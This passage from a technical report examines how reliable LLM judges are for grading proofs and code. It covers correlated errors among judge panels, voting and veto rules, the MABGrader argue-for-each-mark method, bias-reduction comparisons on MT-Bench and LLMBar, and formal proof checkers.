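Different models might make different mistakes, which would make their votes more useful. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for correlated votes gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

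10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier judges tested, even when they came from different companies. Agreement among ten strong judges on a proof is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, especially if the proof contains an error that strong models tend to miss.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge was more accurate than a panel of nine, because the weaker judges repeated each other's mistakes and outvoted it. Even when tuned with the correct labels, established methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. The tests included questions about whether one sentence follows from another, which is closer to logic than open-ended chat but still far from a proof.

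Majority voting is also the wrong rule for judges that pass too much work. An example is a panel of five independent judges that each accept 96% of correct work and reject 25% of incorrect work, the rates of the lenient judge in the section on passing and rejecting.

| Rule | Correct work accepted | Incorrect work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 96% | 25% |
| The majority of five decides | 99.9% | 10% |
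| Two objections are enough to fail the work | 98.5% | 37% |
| One objection is enough to fail the work | 82% | 76% |

Majority voting makes these judges even more lenient, while letting a minority veto the work catches more errors but also rejects some correct work. *Beyond Consensus* tested a minority veto on feedback about students' programs and found that it countered leniency better than majority voting, though the judges' shared bias still limited it. The paper also used a small set of answers with known labels to estimate each judge's bias and correct for it. Real judges' errors are not independent, so a veto will catch fewer errors than the table suggests. If the judges already reject too many correct programs, a veto would reject even more.

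### Arguing for every possible mark

If a judge makes the same mistake in every run, asking it to argue for different marks may help more than repeating the question. In MABGrader, a method by Ospanov and colleagues, the model writes the best case it can for each mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair each argument is on a scale from 1 to 5, and the software chooses the mark with the best support.

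The software has to decide which argument the model should rate next. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. After one rating of each argument, it repeatedly picks the mark g with the highest value of

average rating of g + c × √(2 ln t / N)

Here t is the current round and N is the number of times the model has already rated the argument for g. The ratings are rescaled from 0 to 1. The first term is larger for arguments with high ratings, and the second is larger for those with few ratings. Ospanov and colleagues set c to 0.25 and used 16 ratings per solution. The table compares the resulting kappas with those from 16 votes using the MathArena grading prompt.

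| Judge | 16 votes | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Gemini 3 Pro's average overmarking also fell from 1.4 points to 0.3. One solution that deserved 0 got a 6 under ordinary grading because the judge penalised a false definition but still credited the steps built on it. When required to argue for a 0, the same model wrote that the later steps were meaningless without the definition.

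The arguments seem to matter more than the bandit, which mainly saves computation. When Qwen3.5-27B rated every argument five times without the bandit, its kappa was 0.56, nearly the same as with it, but this took 40 ratings instead of 16.

Part of the gain may come from stricter marking. Ospanov and colleagues state in an appendix that tied arguments go to the lower mark, although in their main description the software breaks ties at random. In one example, this rule alone produced the correct 5 instead of a 7. Subtracting Gemini 3 Pro's average excess from all its marks would achieve about three quarters of MABGrader's reduction in squared error. Unlike MABGrader, this correction requires expert marks for calibration, but it is much cheaper for anyone who has them.

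The value of c was chosen using the same 48 solutions, which may make the results look slightly better than they are. The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which rarely exist for new mathematics.

### A remedy that helps on chat can hurt where one answer is right

Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias. The table shows the percentage-point change in agreement with the human or benchmark labels for three of them. Each cell gives the result for MT-Bench first, then LLMBar. The combined method uses a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, judges each pair of answers in both orders, and declares a tie if the verdicts conflict.

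| Judge | Step-by-step reasoning | Both orders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.2 / 0.0 | +0.7 / −7.5 | −0.5 / −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +7.2 / +13.0 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.4 / +3.0 | +1.5 / −11.1 | +0.7 / −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 / +4.0 | +3.0 / −6.5 | +4.5 / −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.0 / +3.0 | +4.7 / −1.5 | +7.5 / +1.0 |

On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method reached 71.0% agreement, the highest of any judge and method tested, at about a fifteenth of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4. But on LLMBar the combined method made three of the five judges worse.

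The handling of ties explains much of the difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so some of the extra ties a judge declares there will be right. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is an error. The same is true of pairs in which only one program or calculation is correct. The LLMBar results are therefore probably the better guide for mathematics and code, although Soumik does not report the effect of each method on either separately. When a judge's verdicts in the two orders conflict on a pair with only one correct answer, the user should check it another way.

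Step-by-step reasoning was the only one of these methods that never lowered agreement, but most of its gains were small. On each benchmark, only Claude's gain was clearly larger than chance would explain.

### When a program can replace the judge

Tests can show whether a program works, without a judge, if the task specifies exactly what the program should do and the tests cover the cases that matter. Ordinary tests do not show whether code is readable, secure or easy to change, so a judge may still be useful for assessing those qualities.

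With formal proof checkers such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle, a person or model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, no judge needs to decide whether the argument is valid. Polished wording and familiar technical terms cannot influence the result.

A person or an LLM judge still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, which is usually much less work than checking the proof. For example, someone could formally prove that the faulty function returns True exactly when 4 divides the year. The proof would be valid, but the statement leaves out the rule for century years.

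A proof checker also gives no partial credit. It rejects a proof with one missing lemma just as it rejects nonsense, so it cannot replace a grader who has to choose between a 2 and a 6. It does not assess whether a proof is clear or uses a method the course allows. In both fields, it makes sense to let a program check whatever it can and to ask the judge only about the rest.
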